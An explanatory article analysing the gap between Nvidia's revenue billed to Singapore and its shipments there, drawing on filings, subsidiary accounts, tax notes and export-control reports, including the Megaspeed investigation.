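# Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue: what the gap between billing and shipment shows

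## What did Nvidia report about Singapore?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train and run AI systems. It files quarterly and annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a note in each report divides its revenue by country. In its annual report for fiscal year 2025 (FY2025), which ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia (2025) attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers with a billing address in Singapore. In a footnote to the revenue table, it reported that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue.

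The first figure made Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue after the United States. The second figure implies that nearly all the hardware went somewhere else. Some readers attributed the difference to the ordinary practice of multinational companies paying bills through a regional office. Others suspected that processors US law keeps out of China were passing through Singapore on their way there. Outsiders can no longer track the figure, because Nvidia stopped publishing a Singapore line in November 2025 and now sorts revenue by where its customers are headquartered, as Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) explains.

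### Five places in one order

A single order of AI hardware can involve five different places, and until late 2025 Nvidia recorded only one of them in its geographic table. In an invented example, a cloud company orders servers for a new data center in Ohio from a server maker with its head office in California. The server maker buys the $100 million of Nvidia processors it needs through its purchasing office in Singapore and asks Nvidia to deliver them to a factory in Taiwan, where workers fit them into servers.

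| Place | In the example | Where it enters Nvidia's published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's selling subsidiary | Singapore | Nowhere in the geographic table |
| Billing location of the buyer | Singapore | Basis of the geographic table until mid-2025 |
| Shipping location | Taiwan | Only in remarks about the Singapore line |
| Headquarters location of the buyer | California | Basis of the geographic table since November 2025 |
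| End customer's data center | Ohio | Nowhere |

The most confusion comes from Nvidia's own company in Singapore, Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd, which sells to customers in other countries. Nvidia's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Januar 2023 und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2023/2023* (2024), the annual accounts of the group's German subsidiary, states in its German text that ownership of Nvidia's products passes directly from Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd to customers. The English translation printed beside it mentions only "NVIDIA group companies". The German subsidiary does research and promotes the products, but signs no contracts with outside customers. A server maker in Munich might therefore buy from the Singapore company. That purchase would still not have counted as Singapore revenue, because Nvidia sorted revenue by the customer's billing address, not the seller's, so the subsidiary's existence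 cannot by itself account for the $23.7 billion.

In the example, Nvidia would have reported the full $100 million under Singapore, where the server maker has its purchasing office. The shipping location is Taiwan because Nvidia sends the goods there. The server maker later sends the finished servers to Ohio, but Nvidia's shipping figures include only the first delivery. Under the new method, the same $100 million counts as United States revenue because the buyer has its headquarters in California.

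If the cloud company puts the servers in Frankfurt instead, the seller, billing office, factory and headquarters stay the same, and so does every number Nvidia publishes.

### Direct customers and end customers

The buyer in the example is a direct customer, meaning a company that buys from Nvidia itself. Nvidia counts distributors, makers of add-in boards such as graphics cards, and system integrators, which assemble complete installations, as direct customers. It also includes "original equipment manufacturers", which sell servers under their own brand, and "original design manufacturers", which design and build servers for other companies. The cloud company is the end customer, the one that finally owns or uses the hardware. In its filings, Nvidia calls such companies indirect customers when they buy through a direct customer, and gives as examples cloud providers, consumer internet companies,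 other businesses and public bodies.

The same company can be both a direct and an indirect customer. Nvidia notes that certain customers may buy from it directly and then complete the build with their own staff or an outside integrator. A large cloud company could therefore be a direct customer for one order and an indirect customer for the next. The distinction matters for Singapore because Nvidia invoices the direct customer. When an end customer bought its servers from a server maker, the table counted the sale under the server maker's billing location and did not show the end customer.

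A few direct customers account for a large part of Nvidia's revenue. In FY2025, three of them accounted for 12%, 11% and 11%. In the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, one accounted for 23% and another for 16%, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025). Total revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so those two customers supplied about $10.8 billion and $7.5 billion. The Singapore line was $10.2 billion. Nvidia didn't name either customer or give their billing addresses, so we can't tell from these figures which customers made up the Singapore line. But a single customer of that size could have raised or lowered it by billions of dollars by moving its invoices from one office to another, without any change in where the hardware went.

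### What the export controls restrict

The gap drew interest outside accounting mainly because the United States controls the export of AI chips. In August 2022 the US government announced license requirements for exports of two Nvidia data-center processors, the A100 and the H100, to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2024). It revised the rules in October 2023 to make them harder to get around. Until then, China and the other affected destinations had brought in about a quarter of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Fortune (2023) reported.

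A sale can need a license because of its destination, its end user or the buyer's owner. The destination rule also covers goods that travel lawfully to a third country and then move on to China. The end-user rule covers companies on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which sellers may not supply without permission, even outside China. Ownership mattered in the requirement that the government imposed in April 2025 on the H20, a weaker chip sold in China until then. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 27 April 2025 describes the requirement as applying to exports to China and to "D:5" countries, which are under a US arms embargo, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of those places. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore a restricted buyer.

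An invoice address triggers none of these tests. Singapore was not a restricted destination in these years, and a local company without a restricted parent could buy H100s for its own use there. The "AI Diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide for Nvidia's most popular data-center products, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The controls forbid diversion, which means moving controlled hardware to a buyer or a country that the rules do not allow. A Singapore billing address does not show whether a customer is doing that.

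### The Singapore line, 2023 to 2025

Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2023), part of its report for the quarter that ended on 29 October 2023, lists Singapore separately. Revenue there was $2.7 billion, or 15% of the company's total, up from $536 million a year earlier. In NBC Washington's *One tiny country drove 15% of Nvidia's revenue*, Maybank analyst Jarick Seet guessed that the money reflected Singapore's many data centers. This was a reasonable guess at the time because Nvidia had not yet published anything about where the goods went.

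Nvidia then dropped the Singapore line for one report. Its annual report for FY2024 named only the United States, Taiwan and China, and put $10.2 billion under "Other countries". A year later, Nvidia split that sum into $6.8 billion for Singapore, or 11% of FY2024 revenue, and $3.4 billion for everywhere else. The Singapore line returned in the report for the quarter to 28 April 2024 and stayed until the one for the quarter to 27 July 2025.

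The table below gives revenue by billing location in millions of dollars. Nvidia files no separate report for its fiscal fourth quarter, so the two January rows, marked with an asterisk, are annual totals minus the totals for the first nine months. The figures for the quarters ending in April and July 2023 come from comparison columns in the following year's reports.

| Quarter ended | Singapore | Share of total | United States | Taiwan | China (incl. Hong Kong) | Other | Total |
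|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Apr 2023 | 762 | 11% | 2,385 | 1,796 | 1,590 | 659 | 7,192 |
| 30 Jul 2023 | 1,042 | 8% | 6,043 | 2,839 | 2,740 | 843 | 13,507 |
| 29 Oct 2023 | 2,702 | 15% | 6,302 | 4,333 | 4,030 | 753 | 18,120 |
| 28 Jan 2024* | 2,325 | 11% | 12,236 | 4,437 | 1,946 | 1,159 | 22,103 |
| 28 Apr 2024 | 4,037 | 16% | 13,496 | 4,373 | 2,491 | 1,647 | 26,044 |
| 28 Jul 2024 | 5,622 | 19% | 13,022 | 5,740 | 3,667 | 1,989 | 30,040 |
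| 27 Oct 2024 | 7,697 | 22% | 14,800 | 5,153 | 5,416 | 2,016 | 35,082 |
| 26 Jan 2025* | 6,328 | 16% | 19,939 | 5,307 | 5,534 | 2,223 | 39,331 |
| 27 Apr 2025 | 9,017 | 20% | 20,739 | 7,158 | 5,522 | 1,626 | 44,062 |
| 27 Jul 2025 | 10,156 | 22% | 23,470 | 8,529 | 2,769 | 1,819 | 46,743 |

Over these ten quarters, Nvidia attributed $49.7 billion to Singapore, about 18% of its total revenue. Singapore-billed revenue grew thirteenfold from the first row of the table to the last, while total revenue grew six and a half times. Most of that growth came during the AI boom. Between FY2023 and FY2025, Singapore-billed revenue rose about tenfold and Nvidia's revenue from data-center processors about ninefold, while total revenue rose a little less than fivefold. The similar growth in Singapore-billed and data-center processor revenue suggests that customers billed in Singapore were buying mainly AI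 hardware, but Nvidia never published a breakdown of its Singapore revenue by product.

Nvidia was also billing through Singapore before the US export controls began. The comparison columns in its October 2023 report imply that Singapore accounted for about $1.4 billion, or 9.5% of revenue, from February to July 2022, the half-year before the first controls. The controls therefore aren't needed to explain why Singapore had a substantial share of revenue, but the 2022 figure doesn't show why that share later rose to more than 20%.

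Revenue billed to Singapore fell in both January quarters while total revenue rose, as one might expect if a handful of large orders made up much of it. In the quarter after the October 2023 revision of the controls, revenue billed to China halved and revenue billed to Singapore also fell, but the Singapore figure rose by almost three-quarters in the following quarter. The second sharp drop in the China column, in the last row, was caused by the new license requirement for H20 chips. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of these chips in the quarter to April 2025, before the requirement took hold, and none to customers based in China in the quarter to July.

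### How Nvidia's caveat changed

Nvidia changed the wording around the table as well as the numbers in it. In its report for the quarter to October 2023, Nvidia said only that it assigned revenue by the customer's billing location. In its FY2024 annual report, it added that the end customer might be somewhere else, but neither document mentioned shipping.

Nvidia first mentioned shipping in its report for the quarter to 28 April 2024. It wrote that most of the shipments behind its Singapore revenue had gone to "either the United States or Taiwan", and that shipments to Singapore itself were "insignificant". This was the most informative caveat in the series about destinations, but it is still imprecise, because "most" can mean anything over half. If Nvidia was measuring by value, as much as $2 billion of that quarter's $4.0 billion in Singapore revenue might have come from goods shipped to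 other countries.

Three months later, Nvidia dropped the two country names. Its *Segment Information* (2024) for the quarter to 28 July 2024 states that most of these shipments went to "locations other than Singapore" and that shipments to Singapore were again insignificant. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2024) for the quarter to 27 October 2024 repeats the sentence. Neither note gives a reason for the change. The new wording fit the same facts but no longer showed where any of the hardware had gone.

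In its annual report of February 2025, Nvidia added a footnote to the Singapore line saying that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing" and that its products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". The footnote put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of revenue. This figure replaced the word "insignificant", which Nvidia's filings had not defined.

Nvidia gave the ceiling in only one report. In the filing for the quarter to 27 April 2025, it kept the sentence about invoicing and shipping but dropped the percentage. It said instead that over 99% of the "controlled Data Center compute revenue" billed to Singapore was for orders from customers based in the United States. How much this shows depends on what counts as a US-based customer. Nvidia defined the controlled products by two codes in the US export rules, 3A090.a and 4A090.a, and listed eleven of them, from the A100 to the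 GB200. In the next report, for the quarter to 27 July 2025, it repeated the 99% statement for both the quarter and the half-year, keeping the two codes but leaving out the list.

Nvidia's caveat therefore changed from describing where the goods went to describing who had ordered them. Its two most precise statements also cover different periods. The upper limit on shipments applies to the year that ended in January 2025, and the 99% figure applies to the following six months. Nvidia did not publish both figures for the same period, so combining them requires assuming that the pattern of orders and deliveries stayed much the same from one year to the next.

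### The size of the gap

Nvidia's total revenue in FY2025 was $130.5 billion. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of that, or under $2.6 billion, while customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion. Even if all the hardware shipped to Singapore went to those customers, at least $21.1 billion of their purchases, or 89%, must have gone elsewhere.

The true amount could be anything up to the full $23.7 billion, because some of the hardware that reached Singapore may have been billed to customers in other countries. For example, an American company could be billed in California for hardware in its Singapore data center. A small qualification in the other direction is that Nvidia's revenue includes software and cloud services, which have no delivery address, and Nvidia did not publish how much of the Singapore line they made up. Strictly, the $21.1 billion is revenue billed to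 Singapore for which no hardware arrived there.

Nvidia's wording points to the upper part of the range. If shipments to Singapore had been close to the 2% ceiling and all of them had been for customers billed there, about one-ninth of the revenue reported for Singapore would have come from hardware delivered there. "Almost always shipped elsewhere" would be a generous description of the other eight-ninths. Either the actual percentage was well under 2%, or much of the hardware that arrived in Singapore was billed in another country. Nvidia may also have been counting shipments in one sentence and dollars in the other.

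Processor shipments to Singapore, at "less than 2%" of Nvidia's revenue, could still have been worth just under $2.6 billion. That is more than Nvidia's revenue for the year from automotive ($1.7 billion) or professional graphics ($1.9 billion), but far too little to account for the billing figure.

Nvidia published a percentage only for FY2025, so the same calculation can't be done for any other period. In the first half of FY2026, revenue was $90.8 billion, of which $19.2 billion was billed to Singapore. If the FY2025 ceiling had also held for those six months, the gap would have been at least $17.4 billion. That figure is a projection from FY2025, and Nvidia did not report it.

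The subtraction shows that the hardware went somewhere other than Singapore, but not where. Nvidia published no table of revenue by shipping location, and the only caveat that named destinations covered "most" of the shipments in a single quarter. From the published figures alone, the $21.1 billion of hardware could have gone to server factories in Taiwan, data centers in the United States, or any other country Nvidia delivers to.

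## Why would buyers be invoiced in Singapore for hardware sent elsewhere?

Nvidia says the gap exists because its customers centralize their invoicing in Singapore. They usually do this through a regional purchasing office, a subsidiary that buys for the whole corporate group and may never handle the goods.

### How a purchasing office works

The server maker in the earlier example has its head office in California, a purchasing company in Singapore and a factory in Taiwan. The factory tells the Singapore company how many processors it needs. The Singapore company adds up the requests from all the group's factories, sends Nvidia an order for $100 million and gives the Taiwanese factory as the delivery address. Nvidia sends the processors directly to Taiwan and the invoice to Singapore. The Singapore company pays Nvidia, then sells the processors to its sister company in Taiwan for slightly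 more, say $100.5 million.

Nvidia records only the first sale. The second is between companies in the customer's group, so it cancels out when the group combines its accounts, and outsiders don't see it.

Some purchasing offices negotiate the price and place the order but have the invoice sent to the factory, in which case Nvidia would have counted the sale under Taiwan. A cloud company can also buy the processors itself and pay a server maker to build them into machines. Nvidia then counts the sale under the country of the cloud company's invoice address.

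Two contracts that don't involve Nvidia show that a buyer in Singapore needs no unusual terms to order for a group or to have goods sent abroad. Venture (2024), a Singapore electronics manufacturer, defines delivery in its purchase terms as delivery to "a location specified by the Purchaser". CDW's *Master Services and Product Sales Agreement*, which covers customers of the American reseller's Singapore company, has an exhibit where the customer lists its sister companies.

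### Why companies put the office in Singapore

In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, said global companies commonly centralize billing in their hubs, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). One reason is that an office ordering for ten factories can use its bargaining power to negotiate one price and ask for a larger allocation when processors are scarce. It can also redirect a delivery from one factory to another without a new contract.

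Another reason is to manage money centrally. At the end of July 2025, customers owed Nvidia $27.8 billion, or about 54 days of sales at that quarter's rate. If the direct customer that accounted for 23% of the quarter's revenue took the average time to pay, it would have owed about $6.4 billion at any one time. A group that owes that much has good reason to keep the debt in one company, with one credit limit and one team managing the dollars.

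Singapore also offers tax advantages. Its corporate tax rate is 17%, against a federal rate of 21% in the United States. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, grants approved trading companies a rate of 5%, 10% or 15% on qualifying income under its Global Trader Programme. The Economic Development Board offers similar rates to regional headquarters, and 8% or 10% to companies that manage a group's finances. Companies pay no Singapore sales tax on goods they buy in one foreign country and sell in another without bringing them into Singapore.

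But the reduced rates apply to the purchasing office's profit, which may be very small. Suppose the office buys $1 billion of processors and resells them to its sister companies at a markup of 0.5%. It earns $5 million before expenses, and cutting its tax rate from 17% to 5% saves $600,000. At a markup of 5%, the saving would be $6 million. The strength of the tax motive therefore depends on the markup the group can justify to tax authorities elsewhere, who compare it with what unrelated companies would charge. Nvidia's customers don't publish those markups.

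Tax treaties probably matter less for this kind of purchase. They mainly reduce taxes on cross-border dividends, interest and royalties, and they limit when a country can tax a foreign company's business profits. That helps an office that deals with sister companies across Asia. But countries seldom withhold tax from payments for goods, and the United States and Singapore had no comprehensive income-tax treaty while Nvidia was reporting Singapore revenue separately.

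Since January 2025, Singapore has taxed large multinational groups at a minimum of 15%, which removes much of the benefit of its lowest rates. Singapore-billed revenue stayed at 20% to 22% of Nvidia's total through the first half of that year. This suggests low tax was not the only reason buyers were invoiced there, although a company would be unlikely to move its purchasing office within a few months of a tax change.

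### A comparison with Intel

Large Singapore billings are not unique to Nvidia or to AI hardware. Intel, the American processor maker, also sorted its revenue by the customer's billing location. In its annual report for 2018, it attributed $15.4 billion, or 22% of its revenue, to Singapore and $14.3 billion to the United States.

That was four years before the first US controls on AI chips, and Intel's share was the same as Nvidia's in the last quarter that Nvidia listed Singapore separately. The comparison shows that electronics companies were already billing on this scale through Singapore when there was no ban on AI chips to evade. It can't show who was buying from Nvidia, because Intel's main customers were makers of personal computers and servers.

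### Nvidia has not named the buyers

Nvidia does not directly disclose its customers, as KrASIA's *Singapore joins China and the US as a key AI player* noted in an article on the jump in late 2023. The clearest description of the buyers came from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, in a statement on 1 February 2025 quoted in TweakTown's *Singapore responds to accusations of smuggling illegal NVIDIA GPUs to China*. The ministry noted that major American and European companies have large operations in Singapore. It said Nvidia had explained that many of these customers buy chips through "their business entities in Singapore" for products bound for the United States and other Western countries. The statement makes clear that the offices belong to the customers, which was unclear from Nvidia's footnote. But the ministry was repeating what Nvidia had told it, so the statement does not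 independently confirm Nvidia's account.

Neither Nvidia's filings nor the ministry's statement names an American cloud company or server maker that Nvidia invoiced in Singapore. It is reasonable to infer that some were invoiced through offices there, because few other companies buy on this scale.

Nvidia has incomplete information about the companies that buy through its direct customers. In the July 2025 filing, Nvidia described its figures for indirect customers as estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources.

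### Nvidia's own company in Singapore

Nvidia also uses Singapore as a sales hub. Its subsidiary Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd recorded $117.8 billion of revenue in the 12 months to January 2026, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), which reproduces part of a Financial Times report on the subsidiary's accounts. Sales to another Nvidia company made up $13.6 billion of this. The other $104 billion or so came from outside customers around the world, up 72% from the year before. That was almost half of Nvidia's total revenue of $215.9 billion for the year.

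The growth rate implies that the subsidiary sold about $61 billion to outside customers in FY2025, roughly two and a half times the $23.7 billion that Nvidia attributed to Singapore that year based on billing. The $104 billion is from a different year, so comparing it with the Singapore figure would overstate the gap.

| | Singapore-billed revenue | Outside sales of Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd |
|---|---|---|
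| Who has the Singapore address | The buyer | The seller |
| FY2025 | $23.7 billion | About $61 billion, from the growth rate |
| Share of Nvidia's FY2025 revenue | 18% | About 46% |
| FY2026 | $19.2 billion in the first half, then no figure | About $104 billion |
| Where it appears | Nvidia's US filings, until mid-2025 | The subsidiary's own accounts |

Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd's sales to outside customers exceed the revenue billed to Singapore because they include customers with billing addresses anywhere in the world. Even if customers billed in Singapore bought only from this subsidiary, about $37 billion of its outside sales in FY2025 must have gone to customers billed in other countries. The amount could be higher, because customers billed in Singapore may also have bought from other Nvidia companies.

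The subsidiary had this role long before the AI boom. Advanced Cluster Systems' *First Amended Complaint* (2021), filed in a patent lawsuit against Nvidia, cites the subsidiary's financial statements for four years:

| Fiscal year | Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd | Nvidia group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2016 | $4.1 billion | $5.0 billion | 81% |
| FY2017 | $5.7 billion | $6.9 billion | 83% |
| FY2018 | $8.1 billion | $9.7 billion | 83% |
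| FY2019 | $9.7 billion | $11.7 billion | 83% |

The same ratio for FY2026 is 55%. The ratio is crude because the subsidiary's revenue can include sales to other Nvidia companies, as it did in FY2026. Still, the subsidiary's share of the business shrank between FY2019 and FY2026, while the share billed to buyers in Singapore rose from about 9.5% in the first half of FY2023 to 22% in mid-2025. Growth in the subsidiary's role therefore can't be the reason for that rise.

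The subsidiary's address doesn't reliably show where the hardware was either. Advanced Cluster Systems alleged that the subsidiary had a registered office in Singapore but its main place of business in a Hong Kong science park, and that three of its four directors lived in the United States and held senior jobs at Nvidia. The complaint also cites import records of five shipments of graphics cards, totalling 14 tonnes, that the subsidiary sent to its American parent in 2016 and 2017. According to the complaint, the products came from Hong Kong. The plaintiff had reason to stress the American connections because it wanted a Delaware court to accept jurisdiction over the subsidiary.

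Other technology companies also sell through Singapore. Renesas, a Japanese chip maker, names its Singapore company as the seller in its *General Terms and Conditions of Sale*. Under Ingram Micro's *Sales Terms and Conditions* (2024), Hong Kong customers of the American distributor's online cloud marketplace deal with a "Pte Ltd", the usual label for a private company in Singapore.

### Why people confuse the two figures

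Both figures are easy to call "Singapore revenue", and Nvidia's wording adds to the confusion. The statement that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing" could refer to the customers' offices or to Nvidia's. IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, telling senators in December 2026 about a change in the reporting of the "Singapore billing and procurement entity". The word "procurement" suggests a buyer's entity, but a listener could easily have taken the phrase to mean Nvidia's subsidiary.

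The passage that Slashdot reproduces also mixes them, attributing the $23.7 billion to "the Singapore office" as if an Nvidia office had earned it. In its own summary, Slashdot goes further and says the reporting change obscures a $104 billion business. But Nvidia's geographic table had never listed the subsidiary's sales separately, and the subsidiary's accounts remained available after the change.

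### What the small profit shows about tax

The subsidiary made a profit of $53 million, or about 4.5 cents on every $100 of revenue. Nvidia as a whole earned about $65 before tax on every $100. The most likely reason is that the subsidiary pays other Nvidia companies almost as much for the products as it charges customers, so nearly all the profit ends up elsewhere.

Nvidia therefore has little to gain from Singapore's tax rates. If Singapore had charged no tax on the $53 million, Nvidia would have saved about $11 million compared with paying the US federal rate. Its income tax expense for the year was $21.4 billion.

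Nvidia's tax figures also suggest that it wasn't using Singapore billing to shift profit abroad. *Income Taxes* (2026), a note to Nvidia's annual report for FY2026, places $123.2 billion of the company's $141.5 billion of pre-tax income in the United States. The US share was 87% that year, 92% in FY2025 and 87% in FY2024, so Nvidia reported most of its profit at home throughout the years when it listed Singapore revenue separately. The largest tax saving in the note, $4.2 billion, came from a US deduction for income earned from foreign markets. A reduced rate in Israel, where Nvidia has a large networking business, saved another $3.1 billion. The note doesn't mention Singapore, and Nvidia paid only $156 million in income tax to all foreign countries other than Israel.

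Nvidia may once have saved more tax through this arrangement. The Advanced Cluster Systems complaint described the subsidiary's immediate parent, Nvidia International, as a Cayman Islands company, but NVIDIA GmbH's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Januar 2023* places Nvidia International in the United States. The complaint gives the subsidiary's revenue for the earlier years but not its profit, so it can't show how much tax the arrangement saved then.

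The $53 million rules out a large Singapore tax benefit for Nvidia on the subsidiary's profit in FY2026, but it doesn't explain why any customer chose to be invoiced there. A customer's purchasing office keeps its own markup and pays its own tax, so a customer could save millions in tax even if Nvidia's subsidiary earned almost nothing.

### What the invoicing explanation leaves open

Purchasing offices explain how billing and shipment can differ by more than $20 billion in a year, but not, by themselves, why Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. Either the customers already using Singapore offices increased their orders faster than everyone else, or other customers moved their invoices there. Nvidia published no breakdown that would separate the two.

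The explanation fits very different buyers equally well. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's largest buyers in Asia, according to *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026). US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over possible breaches of export controls, and it denies wrongdoing. In February 2024, Megaspeed set up a company, Speedmatrix, with two addresses in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Speedmatrix received shipments of Nvidia chips from the United States, according to a New York Times report cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's Singapore ties and chip order outlook* (2026).

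The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's internal records, seen by Reuters, list $13.3 billion of contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware. The records cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025 and include transactions with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. They don't identify the final users of the computing power or show that hardware reached China. The contract total can't simply be subtracted from Nvidia's Singapore revenue, because Megaspeed may have bought from server suppliers that Nvidia invoiced in other countries.

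If Nvidia invoiced Megaspeed in Singapore for an order and shipped the hardware to Johor, the sale would have matched Nvidia's footnote about goods invoiced in Singapore but shipped elsewhere. An American cloud company's order, invoiced in Singapore for a data center in Ohio, would have matched it too, and Nvidia would have included both in the same revenue line.

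## Whose purchases were billed in Singapore?

In its report for the quarter to 27 July 2025, Nvidia attributed over 99% of the "controlled Data Center compute revenue" billed to Singapore to orders from US-based customers, both for that quarter and for the first half of FY2026. This revenue comes from the chips that the export controls are mainly about. Nvidia billed a total of $10.156 billion to Singapore in the quarter and $19.2 billion in the half-year. Even if all of that had been controlled compute, customers based elsewhere would have accounted for under $102 million in the quarter and under $192 million in the half-year.

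If the statement is accurate, non-American companies bought almost no H100s or similar chips directly from Nvidia through Singapore addresses in those six months. But the statement leaves out several kinds of product, and figures Nvidia published later suggest that other companies, some of them Chinese, bought billions of dollars' worth of them.

### What the 99% statement covers

Here "controlled" covers only products that fall under two export codes. The H20 almost certainly fell outside them, because it needed no license for China until April 2025, whereas chips such as the H100 had needed one for years. The H20 was also missing from the eleven controlled products listed in Nvidia's April 2025 report, but that list was open-ended, so the omission alone proves little. An H20 sold in June 2025 was controlled in the ordinary sense but wouldn't have counted in Nvidia's percentage.

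The 99% figure also covers only data-center compute. Nvidia divides its data-center revenue into compute, which is mainly processors, and networking, which is the equipment that connects them. In the July quarter, $12.9 billion of its revenue, or 28%, came from networking, gaming cards and everything else outside data-center compute. If the revenue billed in Singapore had the same mix, about $2.8 billion of it fell outside the 99% figure. The true amount could be much higher or lower, because Nvidia never broke that revenue down by product.

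In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress applied the 99% figure to all data-center compute revenue billed to Singapore, leaving out the filing's word "controlled". The difference could matter because Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20 chips that quarter, equal to 6% of the Singapore line, to a customer outside China that it described only as "unrestricted". If that customer was not American and was invoiced in Singapore, Kress's version was wrong, though the filing's could still have been right. Nvidia did not give the customer's name or billing address, so the filing's version is safer to rely on.

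Nvidia did not define "US-based" either. The phrase could mean only companies headquartered in the United States, or also American subsidiaries of foreign groups. Nvidia described the H20 rule more precisely, in terms of headquarters and ultimate parent.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia meant the direct customer or the end customer. For example, a Taiwanese server maker that is invoiced in Singapore might buy processors to fill an order from an American cloud company. Nvidia might reasonably have counted that as an order from a US-based customer. If so, the 99% figure depends partly on Nvidia's knowledge of its customers' customers, which it describes elsewhere as an estimate.

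The statement covers only February to July 2025. Those six months account for 39% of the $49.7 billion that Nvidia attributed to Singapore over the ten quarters from early 2023. Nvidia published no comparable figure for the other $30.5 billion, which includes all of FY2025. Both versions of the statement in the filings appeared in unaudited quarterly reports, and Nvidia did not repeat the figure in the geographic note of its next annual report.

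Finally, servers ordered by a US-based customer can still be used by someone else. A distributor can resell them, and a cloud company can rent out their computing power to a customer in another country. Neither would change the 99% figure, which is based on who placed the orders.

### The same revenue by billing and by headquarters

In November 2025, Nvidia switched its geographic revenue table from customers' billing locations to their headquarters, and recast earlier periods the same way. The table below compares the two versions for FY2025, in billions of dollars. The billing figures come from Nvidia's annual report filed in February 2025, and the headquarters figures from the one filed a year later. The differences are calculated from the unrounded figures.

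| | By billing location | By headquarters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China (incl. Hong Kong) | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | −3.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | No line | −23.7 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

Singapore has no line in the headquarters column, so direct customers headquartered there are counted under "Other". That line totaled $4.4 billion and also included direct customers from Europe, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the world. Singaporean companies therefore can't have bought more than $4.4 billion directly from Nvidia that year, which is 18% of the amount billed to Singapore.

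So at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion came from direct customers headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. This is good evidence for Nvidia's central claim that the revenue it attributed to Singapore came mostly from foreign companies that had their invoices sent there. The inference assumes only that Nvidia classified its customers correctly.

The ceiling also limits how much Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, can have bought directly from Nvidia. According to a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Megaspeed's purchases came to nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. But the "Other" line totaled $6.4 billion over a slightly longer period, from the start of FY2025 to July 2025. Unless the letter's figure is too high, either Megaspeed bought much of its hardware through server makers or Nvidia classified Megaspeed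 as headquartered in another country.

The table also shows that Chinese companies were using foreign billing addresses. Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought $25.0 billion, but Nvidia billed only $17.1 billion there. At least $7.9 billion of their purchases must therefore have been billed in other countries, which the table doesn't identify.

### Why the totals don't reveal the buyers

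Different combinations of buyers can produce the same totals in the two columns. The differences, such as $16.2 billion for the United States and $7.9 billion for China, are therefore not necessarily the amounts of Singapore money that moved to each place.

Suppose Nvidia bills $60 in the United States and $20 in Singapore, and later reports that American companies bought $70 worth and foreign companies $10 worth. The grid below shows two possible sets of sales that fit these totals. The first number in each cell belongs to one set and the second number to the other.

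| | US headquarters | Headquarters elsewhere | Total billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billed in the United States | 60 or 50 | 0 or 10 | 60 |
| Billed in Singapore | 10 or 20 | 10 or 0 | 20 |
| Total by headquarters | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Half of the Singapore billing was for American companies in the first set of numbers. In the second set all of it was, and the foreign companies had their invoices sent to the United States. Anyone who sees only the totals can't tell these cases apart. Nvidia could show how much of the Singapore billing was for American companies by publishing the individual cells of the real grid, but it has published only the row and column totals.

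### A minimum for non-American buyers

Suppose that everything billed in the United States was for companies headquartered there. Those companies bought $77.5 billion in FY2025, of which $61.3 billion was billed in the United States, so the other $16.2 billion must have been billed abroad. Even if all of that was billed in Singapore, another $7.5 billion was billed there too, so at least that much was for companies headquartered outside the United States.

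The assumption may well be false. A Taiwanese server maker with an American subsidiary, for example, might have its invoices sent there. The effect of such cases is easy to calculate:

Singapore billing for non-US companies = $7.5 billion − A + B

A is the amount billed in the United States for foreign companies. B is the amount billed in Taiwan, China and the "Other" countries for American companies. Each dollar of A lowers the result by a dollar, because American companies must then have bought a dollar more through foreign addresses. Each dollar of B raises it by a dollar, because it accounts for a dollar of those purchases that might otherwise have been billed in Singapore.

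If 5% of the revenue billed in the United States was for foreign companies, the minimum falls from $7.5 billion to $4.4 billion, and at 12% it falls to about zero. Nvidia published neither A nor B. B is probably above zero. The "Other" line is $3.5 billion smaller when revenue is sorted by headquarters, so at least that much of it must have been for American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies, probably including some American ones.

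The same calculation works for shorter periods. The headquarters figures for the April 2025 quarter can be found by subtracting the recast second-quarter figures for FY2026 from those for the first half, both of which are in Nvidia's report for July 2026. American companies, for instance, bought $58.6 billion in the half-year and $32.9 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $25.7 billion for the first. The report Nvidia filed in November 2025 implies the same half-year totals. It also contains recast figures for late 2024, which can be compared with the billing table Nvidia published at the time.

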